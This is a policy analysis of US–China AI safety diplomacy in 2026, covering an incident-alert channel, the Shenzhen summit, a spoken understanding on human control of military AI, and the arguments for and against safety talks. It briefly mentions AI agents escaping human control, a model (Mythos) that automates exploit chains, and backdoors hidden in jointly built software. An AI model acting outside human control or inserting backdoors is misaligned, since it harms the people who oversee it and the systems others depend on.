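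China already has a domestic definition that its officials might bring to the talks. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body, TC260, issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, which AI Safety in China describes in detail. They cover three kinds of incident:

- Harmful or illegal content, which includes a model that shares hacking techniques.
- Leaks, tampering and other failures of data security.
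- Cyberattacks on AI systems, for example by altering a model or overloading a service.

The guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service, the business losses and the harm to society. One example of the highest level is misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The guidelines also require companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, which would help Beijing learn of them and pass on warnings.

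But this definition doesn't fit Bessent's concerns well. It includes online content that Washington would probably not accept as a reason for an emergency alert, and it leaves out loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face agents illustrated. The two governments would have to agree on their own list of incidents. Until they do, each could keep quiet about an incident without clearly breaking its promise.

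CBS News reported that in Washington the two governments agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. If an AI system in a warship or an early-warning network malfunctioned, a military line might be the natural way to send a warning. Neither government has publicly explained how they would divide the work between that line and the AI channel.

### Bessent's agenda for November

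On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described his expectations for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises his prepared remarks. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also mentioned the direct channel for alerts and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. He warned against illusions about the differences between them.

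This was the fullest agenda either government had published, and it included testing, which the September text had not mentioned. But it consisted of American expectations, and Beijing does not appear to have issued a matching list. Exchanging testing methods would be a limited step, since neither country would have to let the other examine a model or promise to withhold one from release.

Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but did not say whether officials would hold a separate session there. VOA observed a few days later that he also had not said whether the incident channel was working yet.

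### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times. Besides AI, they had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, and Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

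The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a report written in Shenzhen, described the Chinese readout as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. But Xinhua's English text attributes the statement about AI cooperation to Xi and includes no reply about AI from Trump. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship in general.

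At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, but also that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the White House on 20 November, he said that the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi had therefore agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

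This was a new position for Trump, who two months earlier had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He said the two leaders were "going to do" guardrails, which describes an intention, but he did not explain what the guardrails would be. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had announced what they would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries.

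Chinese state media did not confirm the agreement either. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported Trump's remark as a suggestion that the two countries could work together on safeguards. It cited CBS News for some of his comments on the technology and quoted no Chinese official on the subject. The article was favorable to Trump and to cooperation, so its editors had no obvious reason to play down a real agreement.

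Xi's position had hardly changed since 24 September, when he made the same point about human control at the White House in nearly the same words. The American position did change between the two summits, at least in what Trump said.

### The military understanding

Bessent announced the more definite result in a CNBC interview, also on 20 November. The Straits Times quoted two statements by him that differ in scope. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

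A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile defence system deciding whether to fire, sometimes within seconds. A rule about launching major operations would cover very little of this, and would still allow a general to order an attack and then leave the choice of individual targets to an AI system. Commanders and political leaders already decide whether to begin major operations, so this narrower rule would probably not require either country to change anything.

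"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a few seconds is involved without exercising much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

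Biden and Xi's narrower agreement in Lima left similar gaps, but both governments put it in writing. VOA reported on 24 November that no written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen understanding. Xinhua's sentence about human control is compatible with the understanding but does not mention armed forces.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that day that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks, according to Global Times. So the leaders were able to publish a text on a military subject at short notice when all of them wanted one. Xi may still have accepted the point about military AI in conversation, as Bessent said. An oral understanding may be useful if officials later put it in writing, but at present nobody outside the room can tell which of Bessent's two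 versions Xi accepted, if either. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Neither government appears to have announced that officials held a separate round of AI talks in November. They could have met privately. But both countries' officials held several other meetings that month, and Chinese ministries announced them:

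- The two armed forces' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.
- The new Board of Trade held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November.
- Naval and air officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported both military meetings but did not mention an AI round. Beijing was publicising its contacts with Washington, so its silence on AI makes a separate meeting of officials less likely. The Board of Trade, which also came out of the May summit, has begun its own meetings. Although Bessent had ranked the AI talks alongside those on trade, the only AI talks that officials are known to have held were part of a trade negotiation.

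The governments may instead regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times wrote in September that the White House's reference to a next exchange "by November" seemed to refer to that meeting. Bessent attended it, and AI came up. Unless the summit counts, the two sides missed the date that both had published. Even if it does count, the leaders had only an hour to discuss AI and many other subjects, so they could hardly have compared methods of testing models.

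There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works. Neither government appears to have announced a start date, a contact point or a test message. The agreement to create it still stands, and officials may be working out the details in private. For now, if a Chinese or American model caused a serious incident, the two governments would probably have to use their ordinary diplomatic or military contacts.

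The two parallel statements of September are the only written commitments the governments have published on the dialogue and the channel. Neither government has released rules for the channel or a draft of the guardrails.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, where he and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Neither government appears to have published an AI agenda for that meeting. The action plan agreed in Shenzhen could include AI, but Xinhua reported no deadline for it. Trade will also be urgent, because the truce limiting the two countries' tariffs and export restrictions expires on 10 January 2027. The leaders could still put the military understanding in writing or name an office to answer the incident channel, since either step is small enough to settle in Miami even if trade takes up most of the time.

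## The Trump administration's case against AI safety talks, and what altered it

The Trump administration spent its first year dismissing AI safety, but in September 2026 its officials agreed to a dialogue with China. Julian Gewirtz, who had pushed for the Geneva talks under Biden, told ChinaTalk that a safety dialogue with Beijing was a "non-starter" during that first year because "the United States didn't even want it". Gewirtz served a Democratic president, but Trump's officials also made their views clear themselves.

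The administration set out its reasons in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Michael Kratsios's speeches in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the UN Security Council that September. These texts are mostly about regulation and international bodies, and hardly mention talks between Washington and Beijing. Some of the arguments count against such talks but others barely do, which helps explain how the administration could later open a dialogue without retracting what it had said.

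### Safety rules, incumbents and the race

Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He said that the companies already ahead were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. When a very large company asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

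His example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Small firms must pay ongoing legal costs to comply or risk huge fines, and some have blocked European users instead. A large company can afford the same costs, so a rule that looks neutral can protect it from competition. In New Delhi, Kratsios added that a focus on "speculative risks" keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

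This argument works well against rules that apply to every developer, as the GDPR does, but less well against rules limited to frontier models, which only a few rich companies can train. Rules limited to those models would not affect the startups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic did later ask the Security Council for common testing standards, much as Vance would have predicted, but a danger can be real even if companies profit from rules against it. Incident warnings between American and Chinese officials would also cost startups nothing.

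Vance also objected that focusing on safety would make the United States lose its lead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he wanted governments to build power plants and chip factories instead. He credited America's open regulatory environment with encouraging experiments and very large investments in research. A year later, Kratsios could point out that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

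By then, winning the race was official policy. Kratsios described the AI Action Plan as a strategy for doing so, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* that beating China was the administration's top priority. Trump said at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to MeriTalk.

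If coming second would be dangerous and the leader is only months ahead, even a short delay could be risky. A country that agreed to limits would also lose ground to a rival that ignored them. So a government could accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still refuse to negotiate about it. Kratsios added that caution can also do harm. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance but was abandoned for decades out of fear.

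Gewirtz gave the best reply shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He told ChinaTalk that a country becomes more vulnerable as AI models become more capable, and that some people in both countries had "fantasized" about becoming so dominant that safety would matter less. If a criminal uses a capable model to attack a hospital, America having the world's best model does not help the hospital, and the criminal might even be using that model.

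The comparison with nuclear power can also be used to argue for talks, because accidents did much to make the public afraid of nuclear power. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that the Chernobyl disaster led directly to international reporting of nuclear accidents. Someone who wants AI to avoid nuclear power's fate therefore has a reason to want a channel for reporting AI incidents.

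In Paris, Vance acknowledged that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But he proposed no way to address them with other governments, and most people remembered his line about hand-wringing.

### Who should make the rules

The administration argues against international bodies partly on the grounds that they would concentrate power. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios called existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity, an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi he argued that such fixations become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation. On this view, people who fear that AI will be used for tyranny make tyranny more likely by wanting to give a single authority control of AI.

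The administration also makes an argument about democracy. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries have different needs. He told the Security Council in 2026 that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

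The concern about a world regulator is serious. Voters can remove a government that passes a bad AI law, and they can look to a neighbouring country for a better one. They could do neither under a world regulator. If it controlled the most powerful AI systems, it might also be able to monitor or censor people on a scale that no government has managed.

Many governments were not persuaded. Numerous heads of state at the UN in September 2025 wanted urgent cooperation on AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the main counter-argument in New Delhi the day before Kratsios spoke. He said that "a handful of countries" and "a few billionaires" must not decide the future of AI, Telegraph India reported. For most countries, control of AI is already centralised in a few American and Chinese companies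 that their voters cannot influence.

Congress had not done much either. In June 2026 the federal rules for frontier developers were still a draft (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The draft included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Kratsios's argument would be stronger if Congress had already passed the rules he said it should make.

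The UN's new AI bodies cannot regulate anyone, but Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". His worry is fair for institutions in general, though the administration could use the American veto in the Council to stop such a drift.

None of this is a strong argument against talking to Beijing. A dialogue between two governments creates no new authority, and each government stays answerable to its own people or, in China's case, to its own party. Kratsios also said in New Delhi that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". Brookings saw that speech and the US endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration as possible signs that Washington was open to voluntary cooperation, though it rejected binding rules. The dialogue with China that followed was this kind of voluntary cooperation.

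### Keeping rivals from binding the leader

The international section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* treats governance bodies as a place where the United States competes with China. One goal is to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", and another is to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation". Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau linked global governance to China more openly in June 2026, when he dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and at China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

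The concern is that international limits on frontier models would first restrict the country that builds the most advanced ones. China could support those limits, win credit with developing countries, and use the time to catch up. It could do this without cheating, because a rule that stops development at the frontier barely restricts a country that has not reached it.

But staying away from such bodies would make this problem worse, and the Action Plan did not recommend it. According to the R Street Institute, the plan told federal agencies to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for the American approach. The Atlantic Council, in *Reading between the lines*, welcomed the aim of countering China in those bodies but criticised the plan's antagonistic tone towards partners, saying it mostly described them as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought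 into line. That approach did not help Washington win votes. When it opposed the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, only Paraguay joined it.

Distrust of China was the administration's hardest argument to reconcile with talks in Beijing. Vance had warned in Paris that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term" and meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was mainly addressing countries that might buy subsidised Chinese technology, such as cameras and 5G equipment. Exchanging warnings about dangerous AI models is a much smaller commitment than letting China build a telephone network. Still, after saying this to its allies, the administration would have found it awkward to propose a safety partnership with Beijing in the same year.

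### Diplomacy through exports

The administration put a lot of effort into international cooperation on AI outside safety talks, mainly to get other countries to use American technology. According to CSIS, an executive order of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI technologies, standards and governance models around the world. So the administration did want other countries to adopt some AI rules, provided the rules were American and accompanied American technology.

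Kratsios went to New Delhi largely to promote this programme. The delegation included under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told his hosts that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, and that real sovereignty meant owning and controlling the best available systems, which American companies could build for them. The offer had several parts:

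- Financing for developing countries from American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, and from a new World Bank fund.
- A National Champions Initiative, to fit foreign companies' products into American AI systems.
- An initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps that would send volunteers to help put AI to work in public services.

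The standards for agents are the part most closely related to safety. Kratsios said they would give the public confidence in the technology, but he did not propose that governments negotiate limits on what agents may do.

The other main effort was Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips. Seven countries founded it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Its founding text, reproduced in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls trustworthy AI systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but the group works on production and investment.

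In June 2026 the group held a summit in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, announced that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). He also presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity, a separate text with 35 signatories. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction.

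The Japanese foreign ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* refers to entrepreneurship, fair competition and economic security. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the signatories committed to pro-innovation regulation and to joint research on energy infrastructure and critical minerals, and agreed to explore exporting AI systems together. It was an international statement about how governments should regulate AI, which is close to what many people mean by global governance. The administration objected to particular rules and to the bodies that might write them.

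Pax Silica also shows that Washington could organise AI diplomacy quickly when it wanted to. The group more than tripled in size in eight months. Over roughly the same period, the administration went from showing little interest in a safety dialogue with China to agreeing to hold one.

### What Mythos changed

In spring 2026 Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in. Geopolitechs explains that this worried people because Mythos could also quickly produce working exploit chains. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a chain combines several exploits so that an attacker who gets in through one flaw can use others to go further. This work used to take skilled people a lot of time. A model that automates much of it lets an attacker try many more targets.

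Most of the flaws that Mythos found were still unpatched in early May. Until developers fixed them, Anthropic could not safely publish the details or release the model in the usual way, so it gave access only to its own researchers, a few trusted partners and vetted security experts. Other governments also reacted. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to every operator of critical information infrastructure, asking boards and senior managers to reconsider their defences.

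Kratsios had dismissed the risks of AI as speculative, but this one was hard to dismiss because anyone with access could check whether a flaw was real. It was also a risk to things the administration cared about, such as banks, power grids and government networks. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said the administration had been able to ignore AI safety for a year and a half because the problem had not been pressing.

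American policy changed at home as well as towards China. In early May, Scott Bessent told Fox News that the government's job was "maintaining safety" while letting companies innovate (Mitchell, 2026, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government approve frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Hassett's idea went further than anything Vance had complained about in Paris. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for innovation, replied that "China must be cheering" and called the idea more restrictive than any Biden proposal.

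The White House did not adopt Hassett's idea in that form. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity, according to FGS Global (2026), a consultancy. That month the administration, which had earlier warned against strangling AI with regulation, also restricted Anthropic's models. Tech Policy Press reports that officials at first would allow their re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 users have a newer version, Mythos 5.

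The change towards China was public by 24 April, when a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda of the Beijing summit. The official said the two governments would discuss coordinating on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors. Two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the governments were considering regular talks, which might also cover autonomous weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. The Chinese foreign ministry told a reporter who asked about this that it had "no information available". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk he thought the Americans were pushing the topic, though he was not relying on inside information.

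Mythos was an American model, so it may seem odd that it led Washington to Beijing. The connection is that Chinese developers were not far behind. Estimates from that spring, collected by Geopolitechs, put the gap at between six months and a year:

| Source of the estimate | How far China was behind |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 6 to 12 months behind Mythos |
| CAISI, the US government's testing centre | About 8 months, for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 |
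| Epoch AI, a research group | About 7 months on average |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | About 6 months |

If these estimates were right, a Chinese company would have a model like Mythos by early 2027 at the latest. The American restrictions would then do little good unless China had similar ones, because criminals or terrorists could get the same abilities from a Chinese model. Many Chinese models are also free to download, which makes them much harder to control after release.

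Geopolitechs adds another reason for talks. If the United States made its companies wait for a safety review before releasing a model, Chinese companies would catch up faster, so Washington would want Beijing to require similar reviews. The race with China had been the administration's main argument against safety measures. Once officials thought they needed some measures anyway, the race became a reason to discuss them with China.

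It is less certain how much of the change was due to Mythos. Gewirtz and Geopolitechs both credit it, but neither was inside the administration, and a summit was already coming where a dialogue on AI would be easy to announce. Still, Mythos was probably the main cause, and the summit gave the administration a convenient occasion to act. Gewirtz noticed the new attitude in the month after Anthropic's briefings began, and the Treasury official's concern about non-state actors matches the danger the model had revealed.

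### The argument from American leadership

Bessent also argued that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, in reply to those who thought that talking to China meant giving up the race. A country in the lead has more to offer, since the other side wants to learn what it knows, and less reason to fear that the talks are a trick to keep it in second place. The United States might also get better terms now than after China had caught up.

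The American lead in AI is a reasonable argument for not fearing talks, but it does not explain why the administration changed its mind. Vance had already called the United States the leader in AI in February 2025, when the administration treated that lead as a reason to concentrate on winning. In 2026 a new sense of danger made talks look useful, though the lead may also have made them look safe.

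Some Chinese observers hold nearly the opposite view. They told Geopolitechs that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its lead in a technology is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when it is large. The estimates from spring 2026 are compatible with both views, because the United States was ahead, but not by much. Trump's claim in September that it was ahead "by a lot" fits Bessent's argument better, and would be a strange claim from a president who was negotiating because he feared losing the lead.

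Bessent's argument was also useful at home. Chilson's reaction to Hassett shows how quickly the administration's supporters could accuse it of helping China. By presenting the talks as a result of American strength, Bessent could defend them to people who cared mostly about the race. But the argument may not appeal to Beijing. If China thinks the Americans want to settle the rules while they are ahead, it has a reason to wait.

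### What stayed the same

The administration never softened its position on global governance. Landau called global governance a myth in June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. At the General Assembly on 22 September, two days after the New York talks, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). He also mocked people who warned that AI could "kill us all", though he said the government would monitor the technology.

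Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that there was no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with new global structures. A year earlier he had called the risks an ideological fixation, but now he said that the government was already dealing with them. It was testing new models with the leading laboratories, had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and had clarified how existing laws applied to harmful uses, MeriTalk reported. By September 2026 the administration was defending its own safety measures while still insisting that such measures should be national.

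Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, gave the clearest account of what the administration would and would not accept. On the day of the New York talks, he told CNN that Trump and Xi might agree on narrow guardrails for the spread of algorithms, nuclear weapons systems and human oversight in command loops. But he said the United States could not "put a throttle on our innovators", according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. The distinction is not entirely clear, because limits on the spread of algorithms could restrict companies as well as governments.

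Trump kept to this line on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". VOA quoted what seems to be the same remark with "globalist" in place of "robust". The difference matters because opposing globalist regulation, unlike opposing robust regulation, would leave Congress free to pass strict rules at home.

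Under either wording, it is unclear how far Trump's "joint guardrails" with Xi could go. An agreement about nuclear weapons or military commands would need only the two governments. But keeping powerful models away from criminals, which was Bessent's original reason for the talks, depends on companies, so it would require either voluntary promises or rules. The administration showed with its restrictions on Mythos 5 that it was prepared to impose such limits on one company in an emergency, but it has not said whether it would do so as part of a bargain with China.

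## Whether talks with Beijing are worth holding

A second explanation for the gap is that Washington had good reason to be careful, because Beijing would use safety talks to win access to American chips and give little in return. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, has made this argument in the most detail. He led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term. He doesn't speak for the second Trump administration, and he published the argument just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, when that administration was already considering a dialogue.

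### McGuire's argument

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks Beijing believes it can close the gap. In his view, Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting hold of a dangerous model. He points to chip smuggling, the distillation of American models and the Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing sees a safety dialogue as a way to get technology.

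McGuire expects Beijing to regard any limit on its AI models as a form of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire also says, without naming cases, that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He thinks Chinese leaders lack an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but nine months later they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

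He also writes that even if China accepted limits on its AI development, nobody could verify them, and China would probably not keep them. He doesn't explain why verification would be difficult. One reason, which Sullivan acknowledged, is that algorithms are hard to count. Another is that a developer can copy a model in minutes and train it in a data centre that looks like any other. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but the agreement failed for a similar reason. Kimmel points out that it depended on a government's "intent", which neither side trusted the other to judge.

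McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could relax the export controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders, or tighten the controls and widen its lead. He recommends tightening. By his estimate, China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would comply with them because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

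This last step is the weakest. If better models could detect cheating, verification is difficult but possible, and McGuire has to explain why it must wait for a longer lead. His bargain would also require the United States to accept some limits on its own AI when its lead was largest, just when an administration committed to winning the race would least want to. And the danger may come before a bargain can be reached. Estimates from spring 2026 suggested that a Chinese company would match Mythos within about a year, and tighter controls might only delay that.

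### What he would delay and what he would accept

McGuire supports talking now, though he wants to put off an agreement that restricts AI development. He wrote that Trump and Xi should discuss AI in Beijing, and he accepts a regular dialogue if it covers only safety, keeps export controls off the agenda and is accompanied by tighter controls. He thinks such meetings could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander, who reject much of his approach, quote him as saying that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". VOA reported that after the September summit he told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

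His argument therefore supports refusing to negotiate limits, but not refusing to meet. Anyone who opposes all talks would have to show that even a narrow dialogue does harm. Kimmel, who favours talks, summarises how a sceptic might argue this. Either government might want to talk and do nothing, because talks fill out a summit document, make that government look responsible and delay binding rules. This is a fair warning about China's motives, but the Trump administration doesn't want binding international rules either, so there is little for Beijing to delay.

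In November 2026 Washington did something close to what McGuire had proposed, tightening chip controls three days before Trump discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But the controls fell short of the "maximum pressure" McGuire wanted, because Chinese firms could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump also suggested they might buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once those were no longer the most advanced.

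### "Chips for safety"

McGuire most wants to avoid a "chips for safety" trade, in which the United States would loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Washington rejected this trade in 2024, and most of the American analysts who favour talks also oppose it. Singer thinks Washington should turn it down again. Sheehan argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that a government has to want safety for its own sake, because the problem keeps changing and a half-hearted concession to another country would not solve it. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips. The trade would also be unequal, because China could abandon a safety measure at any time, while the United States could not take back chips it had delivered.

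Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, is an exception. He calls the export controls "an act of aggression", according to the news site Domino Theory, and would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact because they did not prevent China from building powerful AI. But if the controls have had so little effect, Beijing may not concede much to have them loosened.

Others disagree about whether the controls help or hurt safety, even if they aren't part of a trade. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy memo that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, so a longer American lead would make everyone safer. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policy. Paul Triolo replied that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks on safety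 harder.

There is also some doubt about how badly Beijing wants the chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that earlier American offers of the H200 failed because Beijing slowed the purchases. Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, but some officials feared depending on American technology. According to the American account of the New York talks, export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Beijing may still want Washington to lift the controls, but neither episode suggests that it will discuss safety only in return for chips.

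### Three cases for narrow talks

Singer replies to McGuire that China has changed since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. Singer concludes that both sides now take such risks seriously and can hold a conversation that was impossible in 2024. Lee saw a similar change after Mythos. Beijing first suspected hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, then began to worry that American firms would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed.

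Other evidence about China is mixed. Chinese researchers are clearly interested in AI safety, but many companies do not yet routinely publish what outsiders would need to check their work. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (American Security Project, 2025), a review of thirty companies, found that 60 per cent of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks from their products.

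Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", which depends less on Chinese goodwill. Each country would improve its own testing and safeguards for its own security, whatever the other did, and officials would meet to share methods and explain what they were doing. He thinks the Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models without copying its censorship. He would welcome a binding agreement but doesn't think one is likely now.

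Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues for talks between the two governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao wants them to start with misuse by non-state actors, where their interests overlap most, and to set up a technical working group on how models malfunction. Xiao also criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while expanding its restrictions on Chinese AI, and Beijing for asking for technical talks without publishing a clear agenda for them.

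None of these writers expects a treaty soon, so their views are closer to McGuire's than they first appear, but they disagree with him on three premises.

McGuire and Singer disagree about how seriously Beijing takes the risks. McGuire relies heavily on the Geneva talks and on China's older attitude to arms control, and Singer on what Chinese laboratories have done since. Singer's evidence is more recent, but it concerns scientists, and officials decide what China says in talks.

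McGuire and Sheehan also differ on what the talks are for. McGuire judges them mainly by whether they could lead to an agreement that limits AI, while Sheehan wants them for the information. If China promises nothing, its record of keeping promises matters much less, and so does verification. Sheehan accepts that Chinese officials could still mislead the Americans about what they are doing, but he argues that detailed discussion usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. That seems right, but a well-informed official could still misdescribe what a laboratory does.

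They also disagree about pressure. McGuire thinks it will make Beijing more willing to compromise, while Xiao asks both governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The events of November 2026 don't settle the matter. Xi met Trump and discussed AI safety three days after the new chip controls, but neither government has announced that its officials held the round of AI talks due that month.

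### Exchanging test methods

Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models, which carries some risk. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, testers have to draw out everything it can do. The prompts, software tools and expert questions they use would also help someone trying to make such a virus.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of such cooperation. It could speed up AI development in general, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets, or give one side a chance for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. Tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers are especially sensitive because they may draw on secret knowledge about weapons. The researchers think shared protocols and verification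 methods may be better subjects for rivals to cooperate on.

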